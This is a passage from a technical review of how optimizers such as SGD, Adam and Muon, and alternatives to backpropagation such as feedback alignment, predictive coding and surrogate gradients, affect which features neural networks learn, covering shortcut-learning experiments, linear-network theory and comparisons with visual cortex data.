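The two components now grow identically until time 1, when the weak one is complete and the strong one is a quarter complete. The strong one finishes at time 2. The finishing time is $\sqrt{s}$, so smaller components finish first. Dragutinović and colleagues prove both the equal speeds and the finishing time, and credit the first result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025). That paper also covers deeper linear networks, where the finishing time is proportional to $s^{1/L}$ for $L$ layers. The strong component in the example would take four times as long as the weak one with one layer, twice as long with two layers and 1.4 times as long with four.

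Both rules end at the same weights here, so the order alone does not create a lasting preference. It can create one if training stops early or if two features predict the same labels. In the second case, once a classifier has learned one feature, little error remains for learning the other. Zhang and Liu cite earlier work on this effect, called gradient starvation. The linear network avoids it because each component has its own share of the error.

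### A pixel that gives away the digit

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks behave as the linear theory predicts, using their digit-and-pixel task, in which the shape and the pixel each predict the label perfectly. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for 10 passes through the data, in batches of 64.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the networks on ordinary images, on digits without the pixel, and on conflict images. In a conflict image, the digit has the pixel for the digit before it, so a 7 has the pixel for 6. They scored the conflict images twice, once counting the digit as correct and once counting the pixel.

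Under SGD, accuracy on digits without the pixel rose together with accuracy on ordinary images until accuracy without the pixel peaked, so up to that point the network was using only the digit's shape. Under Muon, the two curves separated earlier, and even at its best the network already relied partly on the pixel. At the end of training, on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different classes, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 passes through the training data. Adam also did worse than SGD on this task.

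A network can fail a conflict test because it never learned the intended feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little influence on the output. To distinguish these cases, Dragutinović and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the last hidden layer. The probe could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly from each network. Both features were therefore available in both networks, and the optimizers had changed how much each feature influenced the output.

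The theory also explains why Muon overtakes SGD as the pixel gets brighter. A bright enough pixel becomes the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first. The reversal persisted when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. In those runs, all three optimizers reached nearly perfect peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. But on conflict images, SGD was still the most accurate when the pixel was faint and lost more accuracy than Muon or Adam when it was bright.

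These comparisons use peak accuracy, but a developer could stop training at the peak only if they had test images that lack the shortcut. The difference in final preference is more useful in practice, but the linear theory doesn't predict it, because under that theory both rules should end at the same strengths. Competition between the features under the classification loss is a plausible cause of the difference, and Muon's weight decay may also have contributed.

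### Shared rules and separate memories

SGD's bias helps in the digit task when the intended feature is the stronger one. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for other tasks like this, where the strongest pattern in the data is a rule that many examples share.

The first is a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. It has seven input domains and seven output domains, and each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. Each domain has its own encoder or decoder, and all signals pass through one shared layer of 64 × 64 weights. Each number has the same correct output vector for every pairing of domains. Training pairs each input domain with only two output domains, so it covers 14 of the 49 possible pairings.

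SGD and an idealized version of Muon, with exact singular values and no momentum, both fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly. SGD also produced the correct outputs for all 35 pairings held out of training, but Muon failed on most of them. The shared layer of the SGD network had a rank of about four, which matches the dimension of the task, while the Muon network spread its solution over many more directions.

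A pathway that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a pathway that serves only one. It fits the data before the separate pathways have developed. Setting the singular values of the gradient to one removes this advantage in speed.

The second task uses a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention heads are parallel units that each draw information from earlier positions in a sequence. For a simplified linear form of attention, Dragutinović and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small weights learns one head at a time, while idealized Muon learns all heads together. They also trained a two-layer transformer, with two ordinary heads per layer, to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With a step of 3, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8. Training included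 steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used a step of −2.

The transformer trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as the +2 sequences, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on them. SGD had put most of the solution in one head, and Muon had spread it more evenly across both. The result was similar with three or four heads, and with −1 held out instead of −2.

However, SGD's advantage in this task is fragile. The original experiment trained an attention-only transformer with squared error. SGD also failed to generalize when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, or added the usual fully connected blocks. Standard language models use all three, so the result may not carry over to them.

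Adam and AdamW also failed on the original task. Introducing the steps gradually did not help Muon under any of four schedules. Activating the weights gradually, one head at a time and row by row within each head, helped AdamW, but success depended heavily on the learning rate. This is the most direct evidence that the order of learning matters, because the intervention changes the order without changing the data or switching to SGD.

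SGD can also outperform other optimizers for reasons the theory does not cover. Zhang and Liu trained small networks on parity tasks, where the label is the product of several hidden signs and no smaller group of those signs carries any information about it. With ten signs, SGD with momentum scored 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. All three did well with up to eight signs and were near chance with thirteen or more. Parity has no simpler partial solution to learn first, so sequential learning does not obviously explain why SGD scored highest with ten signs.

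### Experiments that favor Adam and Muon

Much earlier work attributes shortcut learning to SGD's simplicity bias. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network trained to separate clusters of points that have two informative coordinates. They prove that, under certain conditions on the clusters, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, learns a bent boundary that uses both.

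In a further experiment, networks were trained with either Adam or SGD to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with a small colored patch in the corner of the image that also gave the answer. When the patch colors were swapped at test time, the Adam network scored 86% and the SGD network 66.6%.

A harder task, Dominoes, stacks an image of a 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues report a *worst-group accuracy* of 14.2% for Adam and 0.8% for SGD, meaning the accuracy on whichever combination of intended feature and shortcut a model classifies worst. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these scores to 84.7% and 71.0%, so both networks had learned much more about the photographs than they were using. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, both networks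 scored close to zero before this retraining.

The same paper compares the optimizers on four standard benchmarks, using pretrained image and text models that it fine-tunes for each task.

| Benchmark (shortcut) | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA hair color (gender) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
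| MultiNLI (negation words) | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments (mentions of social groups) | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

Adam is ahead of SGD on every benchmark, but on the two image benchmarks its lead is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, Adam's average accuracy is almost 11 points higher, so part of its large worst-group lead is probably due to SGD training that model badly in general. MultiNLI is the most convincing case, because the average accuracies differ by less than two points and the worst-group accuracies by almost 13. Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend Adam for every purpose, noting that simplicity bias can help when test data resemble the training data.

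Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues test the theory more clearly in their paper on Muon and imbalanced data, because they measure which feature is stronger. In their version of the handwritten digits, each digit has its usual color in 99% of the training images. They found that color made up the strongest components of the images and that shape was in weaker ones. As the theory predicted, Muon did better, and accuracy on digits with unusual colors rose earlier than under normalized gradient descent or sign descent, both with momentum.

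Muon also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Dominoes throughout training, although Adam eventually caught up. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI, and the two finished about equal on CelebA. The robustness therefore doesn't depend on Muon's handling of whole matrices. This fits Dragutinović and colleagues' remark that sign descent follows the same path as idealized Muon in a linear network with diagonal weight matrices.

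Another result suggests that Muon's advantage on rare patterns may have a different source. In the second task of Zhang and Liu, the rarest of three pairs of signals determines the label in 10% of cases. On those cases, Muon scored 67.6%, Adam 56.0% and SGD with momentum 55.6%. Zhang and Liu then trained new networks with the first-layer weights from irrelevant background inputs frozen at their random starting values. Scores rose to 84.4% for Muon, 88.6% for Adam and 84.9% for SGD. The rare pattern was just as rare in both experiments, but Muon led only when the networks could adapt to the background noise.

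Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image models on ImageNet and two GPT-2 language models (124 million and 354 million parameters), tuning each optimizer separately. The models trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy on images corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather, and were best at predicting text with typing errors. Their image features also transferred to new datasets at least as well as those learned with Adam and SGD in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

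However, a model could handle corrupted inputs well and still rely on the background. Blurring a photograph makes the object harder to recognize, but it does not create a conflict input, such as a cow against the usual background of a different animal.

Ruan and colleagues also measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that a network's internal representations use. In the smaller GPT-2 model, it averaged 16.0 per layer for Muon and 11.1 for Adam, and they interpret the higher rank as a sign of richer features. In the seven-domain task, Dragutinović and colleagues interpreted a high effective rank as a sign of memorization. Both interpretations can be right, because extra directions help when a later task needs them and hurt when a few shared directions are enough to represent the whole rule. A high effective rank is therefore poor evidence that a network has avoided a shortcut.

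### The same shortcut in a few inputs or many

The linear theory gives each feature a single strength, but *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (Ortega, 2026) shows that this is not enough to predict which features a network will follow under AdamW. Ortega trained a small network to tell 0 from 1 and 2, with an added cue that agreed with the label 95% of the time. The cue occupied either 4 extra inputs, like a colored patch, or 196, like a faint tint, and had the same Euclidean length in both versions.

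Ortega compared the optimizers at equal training loss, testing them on images in which he had reversed the cue. SGD with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, scored 46.9% whether the cue occupied 4 inputs or 196. AdamW scored 76.8% with the 4-input cue and 24.0% with the 196-input cue. AdamW's scores show the same pattern in a trained network as the five-weight example, where sign descent favored the feature spread over more inputs.

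The cause appears to be AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of acting through the gradient. In theory, this limits each weight separately. If no weight can exceed $B$, a hidden unit's response to a cue of length 1 spread evenly over $k$ inputs is at most $B\sqrt{k}$, or $2B$ for 4 inputs and $14B$ for 196. An L2 penalty in effect limits the total size of the weights, so it treats concentrated and spread cues alike. When Ortega trained with plain SGD and capped every weight, accuracy was 76.4% with the concentrated cue and 20.8% with the spread one, almost the same as with AdamW.

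Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty scored 46.4% and 50.6%, no clear improvement over SGD even on the concentrated cue. This limits how far the patch result in *The Rich and the Simple* generalizes, although in that experiment the patch always agreed with the label and training continued to a much lower loss. Ortega's effect also depended on the cue's strength and reliability. AdamW's disadvantage on the spread cue disappeared when he doubled the cue's strength, and at the same training loss the differences shrank to at most 9 points when the cue was only 80% or 90% reliable.

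### Small batches bring back the order

The proofs of parallel learning leave out the noise from estimating gradients on small batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that this noise can restore sequential learning in Muon.

Suppose two components have gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. Without noise, idealized Muon gives both an update of +1. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each gradient, the larger gradient keeps its sign in about 66% of steps and the smaller one in about 54%, so the average updates are roughly 0.31 and 0.08. Their ratio is close to the gradients' four-to-one ratio, although each update still has size 1. If the noise is much smaller than the gradients, the signs almost never flip and the average updates stay nearly equal.

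Jacobs and Burkholz work this out for the two-layer linear network. When the noise is large, the average growth of a component is, up to a change of time scale,

$$\dot\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma}\,(s-\sigma).$$

The speed again depends on the strength $s$, but $\sqrt{\sigma}$ replaces the $\sigma$ of gradient descent, so small components are delayed less. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the weak component takes about twice as long as the strong one to get halfway, compared with 3.3 times as long under gradient descent and half as long under noiseless idealized Muon. As layers are added, the noisy equation approaches the one for gradient descent in a two-layer network.

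Noise can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz used sign descent to train a 20-layer network with diagonal weight matrices on a problem where only the first five coefficients should be nonzero. With full batches, the network fitted the training data but spread the solution over many coefficients. With small batches, or with artificial noise added to full batches, it recovered the correct five. *The Rich and the Simple* reports a similar but milder effect for Adam, which learned a less bent decision boundary with batches of 50 than with full batches.

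The evidence for the batch-size effect is indirect in larger models. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer on ImageNet with Muon and found that smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. They saw the same trend in a language model with 162 million parameters, but quadrupling the batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also scaled up the learning rate. They did not test any of these models on shortcuts.

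Muon learned the digit and the pixel in parallel even with batches of only 64 images, so the noise there was evidently too weak to restore the order fully. The effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, which varies with the task and the stage of training as well as the batch size. Muon's momentum also averages out some of the noise, although Jacobs and Burkholz still saw the difference between small and full batches when they used momentum.

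### When each optimizer should do better

The relative strength of the features explains most of the apparent conflicts between findings. When the shortcut is stronger, as with the colored digits and the bright pixel, SGD learns it first, and Muon or Adam tends to be safer. When the intended feature is stronger, as with the faint pixel and the shared rule in the seven-domain task, SGD learns that feature first, and an optimizer that learns everything at once gives more influence to the shortcut or to separate memories. Smaller batches should make Muon behave more like SGD, so they should help when the intended feature is stronger and hurt when the shortcut is stronger. This prediction follows from the noise theory but still needs to be tested on conflict inputs.

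It is hard to choose an optimizer using this account, because a feature's strength is known in advance only in controlled tasks. An experimenter can set the brightness of a pixel, but neither paper led by Vasudeva measures whether negation words are stronger than sentence meaning in MultiNLI. Calling a shortcut "strong" because SGD relied on it would be circular. With AdamW, a developer would also need to know how the feature is spread over the inputs of each layer.

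The clearest reversals come from toy settings, including the two linear networks, the digit classifiers and the two-layer transformer. The fine-tuned benchmark models are more realistic and were tested for shortcuts, but their pretraining did not vary the optimizer. The largest models trained from scratch, the GPT-2 models and the 162-million-parameter language model, are tiny by current standards. They were tested for corruption, transfer or effective rank.

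Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their GPT-2 comparison because it does not train such models effectively. For language models, the practical choice is therefore usually between Adam and Muon, both of which depart from SGD's sequential order of learning features. The large differences between SGD and Muon in toy tasks are weak evidence of how Adam and Muon would compare.

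## Replacing the backward pass with feedback alignment and related rules

An optimizer works on gradients that backpropagation has already computed, whereas feedback alignment and related rules change how errors reach the hidden layers. These rules therefore alter credit assignment in the strict sense. Researchers developed them mainly as models of the brain, because backpropagation needs each unit to receive its errors through exact copies of its forward weights, and no known biological mechanism provides such copies.

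### Why random feedback works at all

Feedback alignment leaves the update of the last layer alone. For the first layer, it replaces $W^{T}$ with a matrix $B$ of random numbers that never change:

$$\Delta W \propto e\,h^{T}, \qquad \Delta W_0 \propto (B\,e)\,x^{T}.$$

In the earlier numerical example, with output weights of 2 and −1 and an error of 2, backpropagation sent 4 to the first hidden unit and −2 to the second. If both entries of $B$ are 1, feedback alignment sends 2 to each. The second unit's signal has the wrong sign, because raising that unit lowers the output. One step of size 0.1 still moves the output from 1 to 1.68, compared with 2.44 under backpropagation.

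The mismatch shrinks during training because the feedback weights influence how the forward weights change. Each first-layer update is a multiple of $Be$, so the hidden activity $h$ gradually takes on the pattern of $B$. The output weights change in proportion to $e\,h^{T}$, so they take on the same pattern. If training continues in very small steps until the output is 3, the output weights go from (2, −1) to about (2.54, −0.46), and their angle to the feedback weights (1, 1) falls from 72° to 55°. The second output weight still has the opposite sign from its feedback weight, but the network fits its target because the loss falls as long as the whole update stays within 90° of backpropagation's update.

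Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, prove an exact relation behind this process. It holds for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, and for a leaky variant of these units. For each hidden unit $j$, with incoming weights $w_j^{\text{in}}$, outgoing weights $w_j^{\text{out}}$ and feedback weights $b_j$, very small training steps preserve

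$$\big(w_j^{\text{out}}(t)-w_j^{\text{out}}(0)\big)\cdot b_j \;=\; \tfrac12\|w_j^{\text{in}}(t)\|^2-\tfrac12\|w_j^{\text{in}}(0)\|^2 .$$

In the example, each incoming weight grows from 1 to 1.44, so its square grows by 1.08, and each output weight rises by half of that, 0.54. If a unit starts with tiny incoming weights, its output weights can therefore hardly move against its feedback weights. Robertson and Koyejo call this implicit regularization because it restricts which weights training can reach, even though the loss has no penalty term.

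Under gradient descent, the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights instead grow by equal amounts. In the same example, gradient descent would produce incoming weights of about 1.55 and 0.77, whereas feedback alignment produces two equal ones. The second hidden unit is therefore half as active as the first under gradient descent, but equally active under feedback alignment. Both networks output exactly 3, and with a single input they cannot behave differently, so they differ only in representation.

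Feedback alignment does not reliably produce alignment. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (Garg and Vempala, 2021) gives starting weights from which alignment at first gets worse. It proves steady improvement only for a variant that keeps the last layer at its best fit throughout training. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (Song, Xu and Lafferty, 2021) proves that very wide two-layer networks reach zero error with almost no alignment. Each weight in such a network barely moves, and the output layer does most of the fitting, using nearly random hidden features. For linear networks, the paper also proves that a temporary penalty on the output weights restores alignment.

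### Direct feedback alignment and predictive coding

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error directly to each hidden layer through a separate fixed random matrix. Layer $\ell$ receives $B_\ell e$, which it then multiplies by the slopes of its activation functions. No layer has to wait for the layers above it, so all of them can update in parallel. With one hidden layer, the method is identical to feedback alignment.

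Predictive coding replaces the single output error with many local ones. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the difference between prediction and activity is a local error. For each example, the network adjusts its activities over several steps to reduce the total squared error, then changes each weight in proportion to a local error and the activity that feeds the weight. If the experimenter holds the output at the correct answer, information about that answer spreads down through the layers while the activities settle.

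### Where the feedback path changes the solution

In the shortcut example with the input $(3;\,1,1,1,1)$, a linear network with one hidden layer learns the same solution under feedback alignment as under backpropagation, provided its first-layer weights start at zero. Under both rules, every first-layer update is a vector times $x^{T}$, and only the vector differs. The network's overall weights therefore remain a multiple of $x$ and end at $x/13$, so both networks output −5/13 on the conflict input and follow the shortcut. The feedback matrix affects how much each hidden unit learns, but not how a unit divides its change among its inputs. Sign descent does change that division, which is why it reached a different answer. The same argument covers any number of training examples, provided the linear network fits them exactly. It does not cover nonlinear networks, where hidden units can respond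 to different features and the division of credit between units may matter.

A narrow hidden layer gives a different result even in the linear case. Garg and Vempala write the network's output as $xZW$, where $x$ is a row of inputs, $Z$ is the first layer and $W$ the second. Training should make $ZW$ match a target matrix $Y$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, gradient descent changes the first layer at the rate $(Y-ZW)W^{T}$ and feedback alignment at the rate $(Y-ZW)C^{T}$, where $C$ is fixed. The second layer follows the gradient, $Z^{T}(Y-ZW)$, in both cases. Feedback alignment therefore comes to rest when

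$$(Y-ZW)\,C^{T}=0$$

and the second layer fits as well as it can, given the first. If there are at least as many hidden units as independent components in $Y$ (its rank), a random $C$ almost surely forces $ZW = Y$ and the network fits perfectly. If there are fewer, gradient descent keeps the strongest components, while feedback alignment keeps the mixtures of components given by $YC^{T}$.

When $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the first output should be twice the first input and the second should equal the second input, but a single hidden unit can pass on only one number. Gradient descent trains it to carry only the first input, which leaves a squared error of 1. With feedback $C=(1,1)$, the hidden unit carries twice the first input plus the second, and the error is 1.6. With $C=(0,1)$, it carries only the second input, and the error is 4.

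The case $C=(1,1)$ shows why training stops early. The errors at the two outputs are 0.4 and −0.4 when the first input is on, and −0.8 and 0.8 when the second is on. The hidden unit receives only the sum of the two errors, which is zero each time, so its incoming weights stop changing although both outputs are wrong.

The two rules have different fixed points, so this difference passes the test of switching rules. Starting from the network with error 1.6, gradient descent would reduce the error to 1. Feedback alignment would raise the error of the optimal network from 1 to 1.6. Song and colleagues point out that feedback alignment's update is not the gradient of a modified loss, which counts against saying that it optimizes some other objective.

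If one component were a shortcut and the other the intended feature, the feedback matrix alone could determine which one the network kept, but not in a consistent direction. When the entries of $C$ are drawn from a normal distribution, the hidden unit gives more weight to the larger component in about 70% of draws and to the smaller one in the rest. Gradient descent settles on the larger one every time. Random feedback therefore acts like an additional random seed that mildly favors strong features, and training error is higher whenever the network departs from the strongest feature.

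Garg and Vempala show that feedback alignment can leave a much larger error than gradient descent. For a network with $r$ hidden units, they construct a family of targets whose strongest $r$ components account for half of the total sum of squares. Gradient descent reaches the lowest possible error, 0.5 of the total, while feedback alignment leaves at least 0.74 of the total with 99% probability.

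Garg and Vempala also prove that two networks can have nearly equal errors but almost unrelated representations. The target has one component of strength 1 and many weaker ones of strength $\epsilon$, and the network has one hidden unit. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a matrix of 10,000 rows (assuming that is large enough for the theorem to apply), the error under feedback alignment is at most 0.08% higher. Yet the cosine between the two networks' first-layer weights is at most 0.08, so the weights are nearly at right angles. The errors are similar because one hidden unit can capture very little of 10,000 components, so what it captures hardly affects the total error. Garg and Vempala note that in their setting the effect occurs only when even the best possible error is large.

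These results are hard to apply to ordinary image classifiers. A linear map to ten classes has at most ten independent components, and hidden layers usually have many more units, so in the linear theory feedback alignment would fit perfectly.

### The order of learning under random feedback

Even where both rules reach the same fit, they can learn its components at different speeds. Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021) work this out in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, using a feedback matrix that keeps the components separate. As before, let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of one component in the first and second layers, $\sigma=uv$ its strength so far and $s$ its final strength. With feedback weight $d$, the rates of change are

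$$\dot u = d\,(s-\sigma),\qquad \dot v = u\,(s-\sigma).$$

Starting from zero weights, where gradient descent would not move at all, these equations give

$$\dot\sigma = \tfrac32\,(2d\sigma)^{2/3}\,(s-\sigma).$$

The factor in front of $(s-\sigma)$ grows as $\sigma^{2/3}$, compared with $\sigma$ for gradient descent and $\sqrt\sigma$ for Muon with very noisy gradients, so a component's strength affects its learning speed less than under gradient descent but more than under noisy Muon. For components of strength 4 and 1 with equal feedback, the weak one takes 2.5 times as long as the strong one to get halfway, compared with 3.3 times under gradient descent and twice under noisy Muon. When the strong component is 99% complete, the weak one is about half complete, compared with 2% under gradient descent. This model therefore still has a simplicity bias, but a weaker one than gradient descent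 has.

Unequal feedback can reverse the order in which the network learns the components, because learning speed depends on the product $ds$. If the weak component's feedback weight is more than four times the strong one's, the network learns the weak component first. This suggests that random feedback could sometimes favor a weak feature over a strong one early in training, although an ordinary random matrix would also mix the components, which this model does not allow.

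Girotti and colleagues prove that certain starting weights also reverse the order, so that the smaller components finish first even when the feedback is equal. They call this implicit anti-regularization and consider it harmful, since small components of real data are often noise. It happens only if every component's second-layer strength starts far enough below $u^2/2d$, which becomes less likely as the components get stronger. Starting near zero, or setting $v = u^2/2d$ exactly, avoids it.

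The theorem also depends on an unusual starting point. Each component starts very close to a pair of weights that already fits it exactly, but the second-layer weight in that pair has the opposite sign to its feedback. The pair is unstable because the feedback amplifies any small error. The weights eventually leave it and settle on another exact fit in which the signs agree, and smaller components make this switch sooner. The order in which components reach their final weights is therefore little evidence of which features a network learns first from an ordinary start.

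### The accuracy gap

In real networks, the most obvious effect of these rules is that the networks learn less. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (Clark, Abbott and Chung, 2021) compared direct feedback alignment with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using Adam for both. In convolutional networks, the test error was 44.1% with direct feedback alignment and 28.8% with backpropagation. The training errors were 17.3% and 0.15%, so direct feedback alignment did worse mainly because it fit the training data less well. The gap was much smaller in fully connected networks, with test errors of 49.5% and 45.7%.

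Clark and colleagues traced the failure to the convolutional layers, where the updates never aligned with the gradient. They also measured how tightly these layers' outputs grouped images of the same class. Training with backpropagation tightened the grouping, while training with direct feedback alignment largely did not.

Clark and colleagues' own rule suggests that inexact credit doesn't always produce weaker features. It sends the same output error to every hidden unit, in networks built from vector-valued units with nonnegative weights after the first layer. On a single example, each update then has the same sign as the gradient. In convolutional networks of this kind, the rule had a slightly higher test error than backpropagation (33.7% against 30.9%) but improved the grouping by class more. The difference between the two rules' representations was therefore not simply that one had learned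 less. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the grouping was measured in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that distorts distances.

Lv and colleagues find accuracy gaps across a wider set of rules. They assess whether each rule avoids copied weights, uses only local errors and lets inference and learning happen at the same time. In their experiments, existing rules that met all three conditions performed far below backpropagation, and they designed their own rule to close the gap. Feedback alignment avoids copied weights but doesn't meet the other two conditions. Performance also depends on architecture. Girotti and colleagues cite a survey in which direct feedback alignment performed well in transformers and several other modern designs.

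The accuracy gap seriously confounds any test of shortcuts, because a network that never learned to recognize the object can look like one that relies on the background instead. It is better to use a task that networks learn well under both rules than to equalize accuracy by stopping backpropagation early. A network stopped early has mostly learned the strongest features, so the comparison would measure the effect of stopping. Test errors on handwritten digits in Clark and colleagues' fully connected networks were 2.1% with direct feedback alignment and 1.3% with backpropagation, so the digit-and-pixel task would be a reasonable place to compare the two rules on conflict images.

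### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Researchers can also compare networks trained with different rules by measuring how closely their representations of images match the brain's. This tests representations rather than goals, and a series of papers from 2026 shows that the results can easily mislead.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) trained one small convolutional architecture on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or STDP. STDP is a biological rule that strengthens or weakens a connection according to the order and timing of the two neurons' spikes. Leutenegger used an untrained network as the baseline and ran each condition with five random seeds. He then showed the networks 720 photographs of objects that three people had viewed in a brain scanner. For every pair of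 photographs, he measured how much the responses differed in each network and in each brain region, then correlated each network's differences with each region's.

The table gives the average correlations for V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and for LOC, a later region that responds to objects. The accuracies come from a single seed.

| Training rule | Test accuracy | V1 | LOC |
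|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Every rule appears to make a network less like V1, feedback alignment most of all, but all the correlations are tiny, partly because the brain data are noisy. One person's V1 data correlated at only about 0.051 with the average of the other two people's. The average brightness of each photograph correlated with V1 at 0.054, as much as the untrained network did.

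The untrained network's advantage over backpropagation depended on the analysis. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found an advantage of 0.030 when the networks received images 224 pixels wide, but none at 32 pixels, the size used in training. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that standardizing the network's units reversed the advantage, to −0.011. When Leutenegger instead fitted a regression from each network's features to the V1 responses, backpropagation outperformed the untrained network, feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP at every level of spatial detail. It also outperformed the untrained network for all eight people in a second dataset. A simple description of each image's brightness and contrast still predicted V1 better than any of the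 networks.

In another of these papers, a programming error looked like an effect of the learning rule. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) originally reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved similarity to V1 much better than backpropagation did. In a later correction, Leutenegger explains that a software fault had normalized the activity of those two kinds of network differently during testing. With the fault repaired, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation (0.040 against 0.031). However, the predictive coding network's first layer had moved by only about 2% of its starting size during training, and its third layer had not changed at all, so the experiment barely tested predictive coding as a learning rule.

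The design also does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. The backpropagation networks used Adam, the feedback alignment networks used SGD with momentum, and the predictive coding and STDP networks learned their final layers by backpropagation. The feedback alignment and STDP networks also started from larger random weights than the others.

The finding that has held up best is that backpropagation beat the untrained network at LOC, by 0.011, or by 0.007 with standardized units. Backpropagation was ahead in all 36 of Leutenegger's analyses, though the difference was statistically clear in only 20. He found no significant differences at LOC among the four training rules, but the data are too noisy to show that the rules learn the same thing.

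### Truncated credit in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so a weight can affect the output many steps later and through many other units. Computing the exact gradient requires tracking all of these paths. Rules that need less computation leave out most of them.

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) use such a rule in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. It combines random feedback with truncated credit. Write $\varepsilon^t$ for the output error at step $t$, $M$ for a fixed feedback matrix and $h_j$ for the activity of unit $j$. The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes by

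$$\Delta W_{ij} \propto \sum_t \,[M\varepsilon^t]_i\; p_{ij}^t,\qquad p_{ij}^t = \Big(1-\tfrac1\tau\Big)p_{ij}^{t-1} + \tfrac1\tau\,\phi'(u_i^t)\,h_j^{t-1},$$

where $u_i^t$ is the total input to unit $i$ and $\tau$ sets how slowly its activity fades. The trace $p_{ij}$ is a fading record of how the connection has affected unit $i$ itself. It leaves out everything that unit $i$ went on to do to other units. With $\tau = 10$, only 35% of a contribution remains in the trace after ten steps.

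This could affect which cue a recurrent network relies on. Suppose a recent cue and an older one both predict the answer, and the network can remember the older one only by passing activity around a loop of several units. The truncated rule gives the loop little direct credit for keeping that memory, so it should favor the recent cue. This is a prediction from the formula that Portes and colleagues did not test in their simulations.

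Portes and colleagues tested whether an observer could identify the learning rule from a network's activity. Their networks learned to move a cursor to targets through a fixed readout, as in experiments where a monkey controls a cursor with signals from its motor cortex. After this initial training, the researchers changed the readout and retrained the recurrent weights. Some networks used the truncated rule, with a matrix $M$ that only partly matched the new readout. Others used a reinforcement learning rule that adds random noise to the units and strengthens noise that preceded a better result. Its updates are erratic but follow the true gradient on average.

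An imperfect $M$ pushes the network's activity in a predictable wrong direction. Portes and colleagues calculated the change in activity that each rule should cause and compared it with the actual change. The rule with the better match was the one that had trained the network. The method requires $M$ to differ from the true readout, because the two rules' predictions converge as $M$ approaches it. Portes and colleagues also cite work by Nayebi and others in which a classifier, trained on labeled examples, could tell from a convolutional network's weight changes and activity which optimizer had trained it.

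Credit assignment rules can thus cause measurable internal differences between networks that learn the same task, but these differences need not affect behavior on new inputs. In the cursor task, networks trained with either rule learned to reach the same targets.

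## Surrogate gradients for units that have no usable derivative

Feedback alignment changes the weights that carry errors backwards, but each hidden unit still multiplies its share of the error by the slope of its activation function. Some units, such as spiking units, have no usable slope. A spiking unit, modeled on a biological neuron, adds up its inputs into a *potential* and outputs 1 (fires) if the potential reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that the slope of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A slight change to a weight almost never makes the unit start or stop firing, so backpropagation passes no credit through the unit to the weights that affect its potential.

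Quantized networks have the same problem. They round weights or activities to a few allowed values to save memory and computation. The rounding function is flat between jumps, so its derivative is zero there.

### An invented slope for the backward pass

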